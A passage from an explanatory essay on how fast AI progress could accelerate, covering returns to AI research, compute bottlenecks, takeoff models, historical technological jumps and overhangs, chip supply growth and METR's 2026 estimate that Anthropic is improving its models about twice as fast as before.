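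Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure from a simpler calculation. If growth is steady, *r* equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency, staff numbers and the compute for experiments have each roughly tripled every year, so *r* is about 1. Although this is close to 1.2, it implies a constant pace rather than an accelerating one.

The speedup also depends on how far *r* is above 1. In the simple model behind the table, software has to become about 130 times as efficient for progress to be ten times faster if *r* is 1.9, 1,000 times as efficient if *r* is 1.5, and a million times if *r* is 1.2. Nobody knows whether software has that much room to improve. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* estimates that a software explosion has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress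 into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into that time.

All of this assumes that AI does the research alone. To model the present, when people still do much of the research, Cunningham and colleagues multiply *r* by the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI and by the extra capability that comes from more efficient software. Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, and find that each one-unit gain would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to reach that threshold. One unit is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive after a rise of 16 units, which is about 9% per unit. Cunningham and colleagues think even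 9% is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per unit is increasing.

The 15% threshold is uncertain. It rests on the estimate that efficiency triples every year, but another estimate, which covers every part of AI development, is a tenfold yearly increase. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so the reported 9% would already exceed it. But OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than the calculation assumes, which would lower *r*. The laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

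### Compute as a second input

AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and software improvements don't produce more chips. If the important experiments are all large, a million extra researchers may spend most of their time waiting for chips.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, σ is roughly the percentage by which a company will increase its compute per worker. With *K* for research compute, *L* for research labour and equal weight on each, the usual formula for research effort is

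*F* = (½*K*^((σ−1)/σ) + ½*L*^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the square root of *K* × *L*. Suppose both inputs start at 1 and AI then multiplies the labour while compute stays fixed:

| Research effort | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 2 | 30 | 250,000 |
| σ = 1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| σ = ½ | just under 2 | 2 |

When σ is ½, even a million times as many researchers can only double the research effort. A ceiling like this exists whenever σ is below 1. Progress could then accelerate indefinitely only if ideas became easier to find as software improved, and in that case human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find this fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, indefinite acceleration requires the familiar condition that *r* is greater than 1. If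 σ is 1 and the two inputs have equal weight, *r* has to be greater than 2, and all three central estimates are below that.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of four companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations each cover one company in one year and include staff numbers, wages, the rental price of graphics processors and the compute used for training. They looked at how the ratio of compute to staff changed as wages rose relative to the price of compute.

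Their first estimate was 2.58, which would make labour and compute good substitutes. When they instead measured compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless they also get more large experiments.

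The two estimates differ because compute became much cheaper, but the largest models grew faster than its price fell. A researcher's salary could buy far more calculations in 2024 than in 2014, and companies did buy far more, which looks like substitution of compute for researchers. But the price of an experiment close to the size of the largest model rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for such experiments, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

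Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This effectively assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute for experiments in 2024 and 10% for final training runs, though the two sources may define training differently.

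The disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If a run a thousandth of the size is just as informative, the same chips allow a thousand times as many experiments. A fixed advantage like this speeds up research but still leaves a limit on its pace, whereas AI that kept getting better at learning from small runs could keep raising that limit. Chan and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, but they may learn little from small experiments about what works in the largest models.

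AI seems to be getting better at choosing experiments. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much compute as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the models' final scores show no such change in trend. Each attempt could use at most 40 hours on a single H100 graphics processor, so the test shows that AI can get more out of small experiments, but not that their results would hold in a model thousands of times larger.

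Better AI also earns more money, which pays for more chips, and this can speed up progress even if software improvements alone would fade. But companies have to build factories and data centres first, so this loop takes years, while the software loop might take weeks.

### Davidson's three-year takeoff

The best-known attempt to model software, hardware and investment together is *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), which describes takeoff in terms of a distance and a speed. The distance is the extra "effective compute" (physical compute multiplied by software efficiency) that developers need to get from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. Davidson's best guess was a factor of 10,000, but he thought anything from 10 to 100 million was plausible.

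Davidson first modeled takeoff without any help from AI. Effective compute in the largest training run grew about threefold a year on average, and takeoff took eight years. A fuller model of human investment, with more bottlenecks, lengthened this to 12 years. Adding AI's automation of research and the rest of the economy shortened it to five. Davidson then ran the model many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, and the median takeoff was about three years. Part of this last reduction came from runs in which AI research was easier to automate than other work.

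AI's help with research more than halved the length of takeoff in Davidson's best-guess case. A rough calculation shows why the effect can be so large. Suppose that when AGI arrives, doubling software efficiency would take people 4 million years of work. If the chips that trained the AGI can run 100 million copies of it, each as productive as a human researcher, the copies would need about two weeks. Limited compute for experiments could slow them down a great deal, so Davidson's model allows for such bottlenecks.

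The median takeoff lasted three years, but takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in a tenth of the runs and more than 12.5 years in another tenth. Davidson then widened the range by judgement, to between 0.3 and 20 years, mainly because the model left out some kinds of sudden breakthrough and delays in training and deployment. It also left out data and assumed that developers would reach AGI by improving existing methods.

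The model's median date for full automation was 2043, which now looks late. But its structure has held up better than its dates, and research in 2026 still addresses the same questions about diminishing returns, bottlenecks and the tasks AI can't yet do.

### When some tasks lag behind

A chain of research tasks can move only as fast as its slowest part. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two processes that each account for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes one free, the total cost only halves, and further work on that process can't lower it. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. AI could therefore cause a spurt of progress that soon ends, unless it also starts to improve the slow parts.

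AI does best where it can check its work cheaply. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) expect agents to be good at improving prompts and the software around a model, because they can try thousands of variations. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, is harder because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive.

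In *AI Takeoff*, Bodkin (2026) built a model around this difference, partly in response to rapid-takeoff forecasts that followed METR's measurements at Anthropic. In the model, AI researchers run small experiments, try the best result at full scale, and end up with something that may or may not be useful in the real world. "Transfer" is the share of the small-scale gain that survives at full scale, and "validity" is how well what researchers measure matches what they want. AI can learn transfer by trial and error, since every large run provides a clear result. Validity is harder to learn because a system can score well on a test without being more useful, and it may take a long time in the real world to find out.

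In Bodkin's main case, each year of progress at the 2025 pace improves AI's judgement about transfer by three standard deviations, but its judgement about validity by only half of one. AI then outperforms the top human experts in February 2029. If judgement about validity improves as fast as judgement about transfer, this happens in June 2027. The slower improvement in validity therefore delays it by 20 months, which is a lot of time for a company or a government, but the model still produces a takeoff.

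Recent tests fit the distinction, though they don't prove it. On Sherburn's problems, which came with a score, the best model beat the experts. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models had no score to aim for and had to say which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 60% of the 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher and 50% for guessing. However, the researchers' preferences are only a stand-in for good judgement, so a model could in principle disagree with them and be right.

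Reed (2026) goes further in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that automating AI research isn't enough to produce superintelligence. For most work other than coding, Reed expects the necessary data to become available only when organisations throughout the economy use AI. If so, AI could excel at AI research and still need years to learn to run a hospital or negotiate a contract. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think narrow, easily checked skills are more likely to accelerate in the near term than broad abilities. Chan and colleagues add that internet data is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028, though AI can generate its own training data in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

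Outside computing, researchers also have to wait for physical experiments. In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) simulated an agent that makes discoveries by testing one hypothesis after another. Greater intelligence helped it choose better hypotheses, but every test took a fixed time. Even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long in a physical field as in a digital one.

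Most of that result comes from Luuk's assumption that each physical test takes 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulation's more useful result is that if an ordinary researcher already picks the best hypothesis one time in ten, perfect judgement can make discovery at most ten times faster. But a real superintelligence might design quicker tests, run many at once or learn more from each, and the simulation includes none of these possibilities. Luuk also accepts that the argument is much weaker in digital fields, which include most AI research. Slow experiments could therefore hold back physical technology, which Cotra uses to measure takeoff, without delaying superintelligence much.

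Long training runs are the nearest equivalent in AI research. A run can take three months or more, and Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much this would limit a takeoff. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, or use better methods to reach the same level with a shorter run. METR considers long training runs and other reasons why an acceleration might not last. It doesn't find overwhelming evidence for any of them, so it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

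### A jump from a new algorithm

Growth models extend past trends, so they are of little use for predicting the effects of an invention that breaks those trends. Astral Codex Ten traces this dispute to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected AI to develop as farming and industry had, with many people inventing things that built on one another over decades. Yudkowsky wrote that year, in a passage Luuk quotes, that self-improvement would pass a critical point and then reach superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less".

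Yudkowsky's side favours the example of human evolution. Chimpanzees and early humans were fairly similar animals, yet only humans went on to build nuclear weapons and travel to the Moon. This suggests that a modest change in the design of a mind may make an enormous difference to what it can do. If someone found a design for AI that worked far better than present methods, measurements of *r* and σ from those methods would no longer be a useful guide.

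Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how AI might work like the brain, set out a detailed version of this view in 2025. He doubts that large language models will lead to superintelligence and expects it to come from a different, brain-like algorithm. The human brain learns from little data and uses little power, so such an algorithm might not need much hardware. Early versions would seem unimpressive beside language models and attract little attention. Once the last pieces were in place, a small team might reach superintelligence with very little further research, and economic growth and benchmark scores would give almost no warning.

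Christiano replies that people work hard to make AI useful, so before anyone builds a powerful system, somebody will usually have built a slightly worse one that has already changed the world. Evolution was not selecting for technology, so the step from chimpanzees to humans is a poor comparison. New methods also tend to start out worse than mature ones, and it takes many people years to make them work well.

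Events since then favour Christiano's view that weaker systems would become important first. By 2026, AI that was still well short of superintelligence was writing most of the code at leading laboratories. But a takeoff that has been gradual for several years could still end in a sudden jump. AI researchers might themselves find the new algorithm, and Cunningham and colleagues mention that a system built to do well on narrow benchmarks might discover a far more efficient way to learn.

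### What this means for hurrying

Altman hoped that an early AGI would leave less of a compute overhang. But if *r* is above 1 and labour can stand in for compute, takeoff doesn't need spare hardware, so using up the overhang early wouldn't stop it. Software keeps improving on the chips that developers already use, and each improvement lets those chips do more research.

The total number of chips still matters, because it determines how many AI researchers can start work. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. In the earlier example with *r* at 2, if the extra researchers never got in each other's way, starting with 3.3 times as many chips would cut the first doubling from 12 months to under four, and the whole series from 41 months to about 12. So takeoff could be slower if AGI arrives a year earlier, when there are fewer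 chips. This supports Altman only if developers bring AGI forward through better ideas, because buying chips faster would remove some or all of the benefit.

His argument works better if compute is a serious bottleneck. Progress then depends on the supply of chips, so a sudden increase in supply could cause a jump in capability. The jump would be larger still if researchers had accumulated algorithms that help only on bigger machines. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms have no effect until training compute catches up with them. If good enough algorithms already existed, nine times the compute would give 81 times the capability on their scale. Developers who used new chips as they became available would avoid such a jump. But a compute bottleneck also slows takeoff, so hurrying helps most when a fast takeoff is less likely anyway.

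Davidson's model also links short timelines to fast takeoffs. If AGI is easy to build, the gap between AI that can do 20% of tasks and AI that can do all of them is probably smaller. Developers also have more room to scale up, because their largest training runs still use only a small part of the world's chips. This link depends on how hard AGI is to build, so it doesn't show that hurrying makes takeoff faster. But anyone who expects AGI soon because it is easy to build should also expect a faster takeoff, whereas Altman's safest quadrant combines short timelines with a slow takeoff.

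If Yudkowsky and Byrnes are right, even chips in constant use could become an overhang. Developers could switch a data centre full of language models to a much more efficient algorithm within days or weeks. The more data centres they had built in the rush to AGI, the larger the jump in capability would be.

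## What past technologies show about overhangs and sudden jumps

The history of technology gives some evidence about how often progress jumps suddenly and whether a technology leaps forward when people resume work on it after a long interruption. AI Impacts, a research group, has looked for examples of both.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts started with about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and collected historical data where it could. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* measures a jump in years of progress at the past rate, minus the time since the last record, so 100 years of progress made within five years of the last record counts as a 95-year jump. The researchers recorded every jump of more than ten years and called those of more than a hundred "large". They also judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning a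 clear break from an established trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported the results for 38 trends. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 32% of the trends contained at least one. Another five events caused robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years. A further 48 ran ahead of trends that were too noisy or sparse for anyone to be sure. Six of the ten large jumps give an idea of the range:

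| Event | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | About five times as heavy as any earlier ship |
| The Paris Gun, 1918 | Shells rose 25 miles, against about 1 mile before |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | About four times as fast as the fastest liners |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | About 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, against about twice before |
| First intercontinental missiles, 1958 | Moscow to New York in about 24 minutes, against 14 hours before |
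| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Worked at over 90 kelvin, against about 30 before |

Some of these jumps happened when a steadily improving technology crossed a threshold. Aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly that far nonstop. If the Wright brothers' 1903 plane had been able to make the crossing, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. This fits the logic of Altman's argument fairly well, since crossing the threshold earlier, with a weaker machine, would have made a smaller jump. But engineers had little choice about the timing, because they needed most of those years to build planes with enough range.

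Nuclear weapons are closer to what Yudkowsky expects from a new AI algorithm. They used a newly discovered source of energy, they needed a critical mass of material to work, and the United States spent about $23 billion in 2018 dollars developing them. Even so, Grace found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

Other jumps happened in things that few people had been trying to improve. The *Great Eastern* seems to have been built mainly because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, liked the idea. It ran at a loss for years, and about forty years passed before anyone built a larger ship. Features of products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including the less certain ones, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Companies compete fiercely to make AI more capable, so neglected features are probably a poor comparison for AI progress. The two AI trends in the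 study were also fairly smooth. AlexNet, an image-recognition system, was only a few years ahead of a short earlier trend.

A jump often came with a lasting change of pace. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. After the 1987 superconductor, for example, researchers raised the record to around 125 kelvin within a year. A sudden advance in AI would therefore be a reason to expect more fast progress, although Grace says this pattern is a quick observation that needs checking.

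On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance of a large, robust jump in any given year, and such jumps accounted for 14% of all progress. The 14% figure is a better guide to takeoff, because takeoff would involve a great deal of progress in a few years. But it is probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers deliberately looked for technologies that had jumped.

We also can't learn much from these figures about jumps as large as an overhang might cause. Training compute for leading models grows about fivefold a year, so a ten-year jump would mean almost ten million times as much compute at once. The 81-fold jump after a two-year ban on large training runs would be only two years of progress. AI Impacts wouldn't count it as a jump, because its method subtracts the years since the last record, so even a technology that stalled for a century and then caught up all at once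 would score zero.

### Technologies that stopped and started again

For *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts went through several hundred graphs of technological progress, looking for clear trends that stopped and then quickly recovered. He counted a case as an overhang only if something external, such as a war or a law, caused the interruption and an important input kept improving in the meantime.

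The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work. Engineers kept improving engines and developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose very fast for two years before progress stopped again, just short of the old trend line. Few people had much reason to build faster cars in those years, and Heninger suspects someone would have fitted a jet engine sooner if the record had mattered more.

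Technologies can advance unevenly even when no policy interrupts them. Progress in fibre-optic cables paused because engineers had to make three changes at once to get from the third generation to the fourth, whereas most earlier steps had needed only one. Progress then caught up completely, so on a graph it looks even more like an overhang. Particle accelerators also advanced in bursts, as physicists exhausted one design and invented another.

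The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while manufacturing generally improved. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper. A reader proposed the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s as a better example, because the United States built an enormous fleet soon after they ended. Heninger found no data on fleet size that he trusted to within a factor of two. World War II also gave the country an obvious reason to build ships, whether or not the treaties had held it back.

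Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower pace after a pause. One reason is that governments rarely lift a ban completely. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences temporarily stopped experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists replaced the ban with strict guidelines a year later, and the rules are still tighter than before the ban. Another reason is that investors and students move to other fields and may be slow to return. Chip makers would also lose orders, whereas jet engine makers got almost no business from record-breaking cars.

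This is decent evidence that catch-up isn't automatic. We can't use it to estimate how often catch-up follows a pause, because hardly any of the technologies in those graphs went through the right kind of pause. Even if half of all such pauses led to catch-up, a search that found only two or three pauses might turn up only one example. Also, none of the cases closely resembles a ban that stops only the largest training runs while thousands of researchers keep working on smaller models.

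### Modern chess programs on old computers

An overhang can also build up without a pause, when computers are fast enough for a task but nobody has written good enough software. This is easy to measure in chess, because old computers can run new programs and the Elo rating system puts people and machines on one scale. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

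In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, whose rating was about 2850. Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 special-purpose chess chips. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, tested how much of that hardware a better program would have needed. Hippke ran Stockfish 8, a leading modern program, with less and less computing power and matched the results to the speeds of old machines. Hippke estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer with a 100 MHz 486 processor.

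Hippke repeated the experiment a year later in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, using better measurements of how fast old computers actually run Stockfish. The date moved to 1997. Chess programs of the time didn't reach that level on a home computer until about 2006, so software was roughly nine years behind what the hardware allowed. The ratings fell slowly at first as Hippke reduced the computing power, and then very quickly:

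| Positions examined per move | Share of the starting compute | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 1 | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 1/16 | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 1/128 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 1/256 | 2802 |
| 8,500 | 1/2,048 | 2238 |
| 4,300 | 1/4,096 | 1903 |

Stockfish 8 could therefore run on less than 1% of its computing power and still match Kasparov. On very slow machines, though, even an excellent program plays badly.

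In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke also found that Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only about eight times as fast over those years. Hippke attributes 50–70% of the improvement to better algorithms and the rest to hardware, although the tests used only fast games. A 32-fold gain in eight years is about 1.5-fold a year, much slower than most estimates for language models.

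The size of the lag depends on the problem. Gwern, who keeps a list of large software speedups, cites a similar test by Fichte and colleagues (2020) on programs that solve SAT problems, a type of logic puzzle. Performance on these problems had improved only about 2.5-fold since 2000, though new software on old machines still beat old software on new ones.

Chess had a large overhang for years, yet it never caused a sudden jump. Grace found that chess programs improved so smoothly that a single result in 2008, four years ahead of the trend, stood out. Programmers found the improvements one at a time, using faster computers to test them. They test changes to Stockfish, for example, by playing thousands of games. A programmer in 1997 would have had trouble discovering Stockfish 8, even though a computer of the time could have run it. An overhang like this causes a jump only if someone finds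 many of the missing improvements at once, and people fear that AI that does its own research could do that.

Unlike Stockfish 8, language models need training before anyone can run them, and training takes far more compute than running them. A 1997 computer that could run a good program might have been unable to train one. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, did worse on slow hardware than Stockfish 8 and needed about twice as much compute to reach a rating of 3000. Large networks may not fit in an old computer's memory.

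Some of the best methods for training language models also work well only on a large scale. In a newsletter on software progress, Epoch AI describes a comparison between the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the older LSTM. A modern transformer was about six times as efficient with 10¹⁵ calculations of training, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times as many. An Epoch AI review of past advances likewise found that researchers had needed a lot of compute to develop and test the largest ones. If so, software can't lag as far behind hardware as it did in chess, because many of the missing ideas would be of little use until bigger machines were available.

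For language models, the closest equivalent to Hippke's experiment is comparing GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released in 2025. They used about the same amount of training compute, but the newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI calculates that this amounts to a two- to fivefold gain in efficiency every year. But newer models often learn from data that larger models have written or helped to select. Developers in 2020 had no such models, so the code alone would not have let them train gpt-oss-20b.

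### Chips and algorithms since 2023

OpenAI argued in 2023 that waiting would let unused compute build up. Developers didn't wait, and compute grew enormously anyway. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, tracks most of the relevant growth rates. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) adds estimates for OpenAI and for the world.

| Quantity | Growth per year |
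|---|---|
| Compute used to train leading language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| OpenAI's total compute, 2024 and 2025 | about 4× |
| World stock of AI compute, 2025 | about 3× |
| Compute of newly sold AI chips, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.5× |

OpenAI's compute grew faster than the world's. At the end of 2025 it used 10–15% of all working AI compute, a larger share than a year earlier. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. If one company could take over every AI chip in the world, it would still gain a lot of compute, but less relative to what it already had than in 2023.

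The reserve of chips outside the leading AI developers has grown in absolute terms. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later. By then, the chips outside the five leading developers were equivalent to roughly ten million H100s, nearly a hundred times OpenAI's supply at the end of 2023. Most of these chips are used for other work, such as choosing advertisements or running smaller companies' models, but their owners could rent or sell them to a developer that offered enough money.

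Companies also use only part of their computing power for any one training run. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, OpenAI's whole supply of computing power at the end of 2025 could have done the Grok 4 run in about eight days. A real run takes months, because companies use most of their chips for experiments and for serving customers. Companies also disclose less about training than they used to, so larger runs may well exist. Still, a developer that suddenly had reason to train a much larger model would have the hardware.

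The record suggests that AI developers affect how fast chips accumulate, which weakens Altman's argument. Epoch AI says that OpenAI started the boom in AI compute by launching ChatGPT, and Nvidia's AI sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. The total compute of newly sold chips grew about sixfold that year and 2.5-fold in each of the next two, or nearly 40-fold in all. With constant spending and chips improving by 49% a year, the same growth would have taken about nine years. Over the first several years, then, moving early produced far more compute than waiting would have. A boom would presumably have come eventually anyway, and it would have started with better chips, so waiting might still have left developers with more hardware in the end.

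Better algorithms have made each of those chips more useful. *The Price of Progress* (2025) uses the falling price of running open models to estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares this with two other estimates and finds that all three imply the required compute halves every six to eight months. In early 2026, Epoch AI's best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure was between twofold and fiftyfold. One estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is higher still, but it measures how quickly developers can cheaply match what others have already achieved.

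OpenAI's chips multiplied about 17-fold in two years. If efficiency also tripled each year, the combined effect would be equivalent to about a 150-fold increase in chips. If efficiency grew tenfold each year, it would be equivalent to a 1,700-fold increase. We can't tell from these figures how many easy improvements remain. Hippke could measure the lag in chess only because the better program already existed. Researchers can't do the same for AI in 2026 because they don't have the algorithms of 2036 to run on today's chips.

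AI companies may run out of spare hardware while they still have ideas to try. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's AI compute, and their compute grows a third faster than everyone else's. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world produced chips. Spending on AI infrastructure was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, and sustaining fourfold growth would require more than doubling that spending every year. Longer training runs won't help for long either, since Epoch AI expects them to reach their economic limit of about nine months around 2027.

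This is the best evidence for Altman's claim. If AGI arrives after the leading companies have taken up most of the world's AI chips, they won't be able to multiply their hardware overnight. But they will also be able to run many more copies of the AGI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew only 2.6-fold.

### OpenAI's pursuit of more chips

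In February 2024, a year after Altman's document, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that he was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand AI chip production. In *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that this contradicted OpenAI's own case for hurrying, because cheaper compute speeds up AI development without necessarily improving anyone's understanding of AI. Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the money, but pointed out that even 1% of it would nearly double a year's worldwide spending on chip-making equipment. Altman didn't address the contradiction when he publicly told critics of the plan that they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or "write Substacks" predicting failure, as reported in *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024).

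Some readers of Lovely's essay made a better case for the plan. They argued that if developers use every new chip for AI as soon as it is available, they see what the extra compute does as it arrives, and no reserve builds up for someone to use all at once. One reader who worked on AI chips added that these chips suit particular kinds of model, so a very different algorithm might not run well on them.

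Other readers replied that if a shortage of chips keeps takeoff slow, a cautious company should not make more of them. They argued that it should speed up everything else and leave the shortage alone. The defence also depends on chips in use being unavailable for anything else, but OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve users and could move much of it to research within days. Specialised chips might protect against a completely new algorithm, but not against better versions of the models they already run.

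OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and in June it unveiled Jalapeño, its first custom chip, which is designed for running models, according to Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026). In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar describes OpenAI's strategy as a cycle in which better models lead to better products, and demand for those products helps improve the whole system, including the hardware. In such a cycle, faster progress in AI also means more chips. The 2023 argument would favour using existing chips promptly while the supply grew slowly, but OpenAI has done as much as anyone to make the supply grow quickly.

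## How fast AI research is speeding up in 2026

The leading AI companies have the best evidence on whether AI is speeding up their research, but they publish little of it. In the summer and autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of help from AI.

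### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse the data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

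The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast scores rose between March 2024 and October 2025 with how fast they have risen since. Anthropic recorded when each model became available to most employees, so the team could include models that the public had not yet seen or never would.

If scores used to rise by ten points a year, a pace 1.9 times as fast means that they now rise by nineteen. Anthropic has therefore made about two years of progress, at the old rate, in one year. Other ways of doing the comparison give quite different answers:

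| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the noise in the data under one method of analysis. The range below it shows how much the estimate changes with the method. For example, Epoch AI's test of whether AI capabilities have accelerated describes two ways to track the best score between record-breaking models. Analysts can hold the score flat until a better model comes out, or draw a straight line from each record to the next. Epoch AI uses the straight line as a check because more frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress.

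METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case part of the apparent acceleration comes from a starting point that was too low. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which could make the 1.4 figure misleading. The public data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

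### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

AI can't yet make major contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. According to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" that suggested AI might do so soon. METR also saw no bottleneck, such as a shortage of compute or data, holding back progress.

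Doubling the overall pace requires much more than doubling the speed of researchers, and Cotra (2026) works out how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is a colleague of the METR team but did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation includes two sources of progress in AI models, more training compute and better software. If each used to provide half of the progress and compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress, because ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2. If software used to provide two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three because nobody knows exactly how large the speedup is or how much of it comes from AI.

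Cotra also assumes that labour and compute for experiments matter equally, so making software improve two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour, the square of the speedup. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's best guess is that Anthropic's researchers now work as if they had ten days for every calendar day, though she says the true figure could be much higher or lower.

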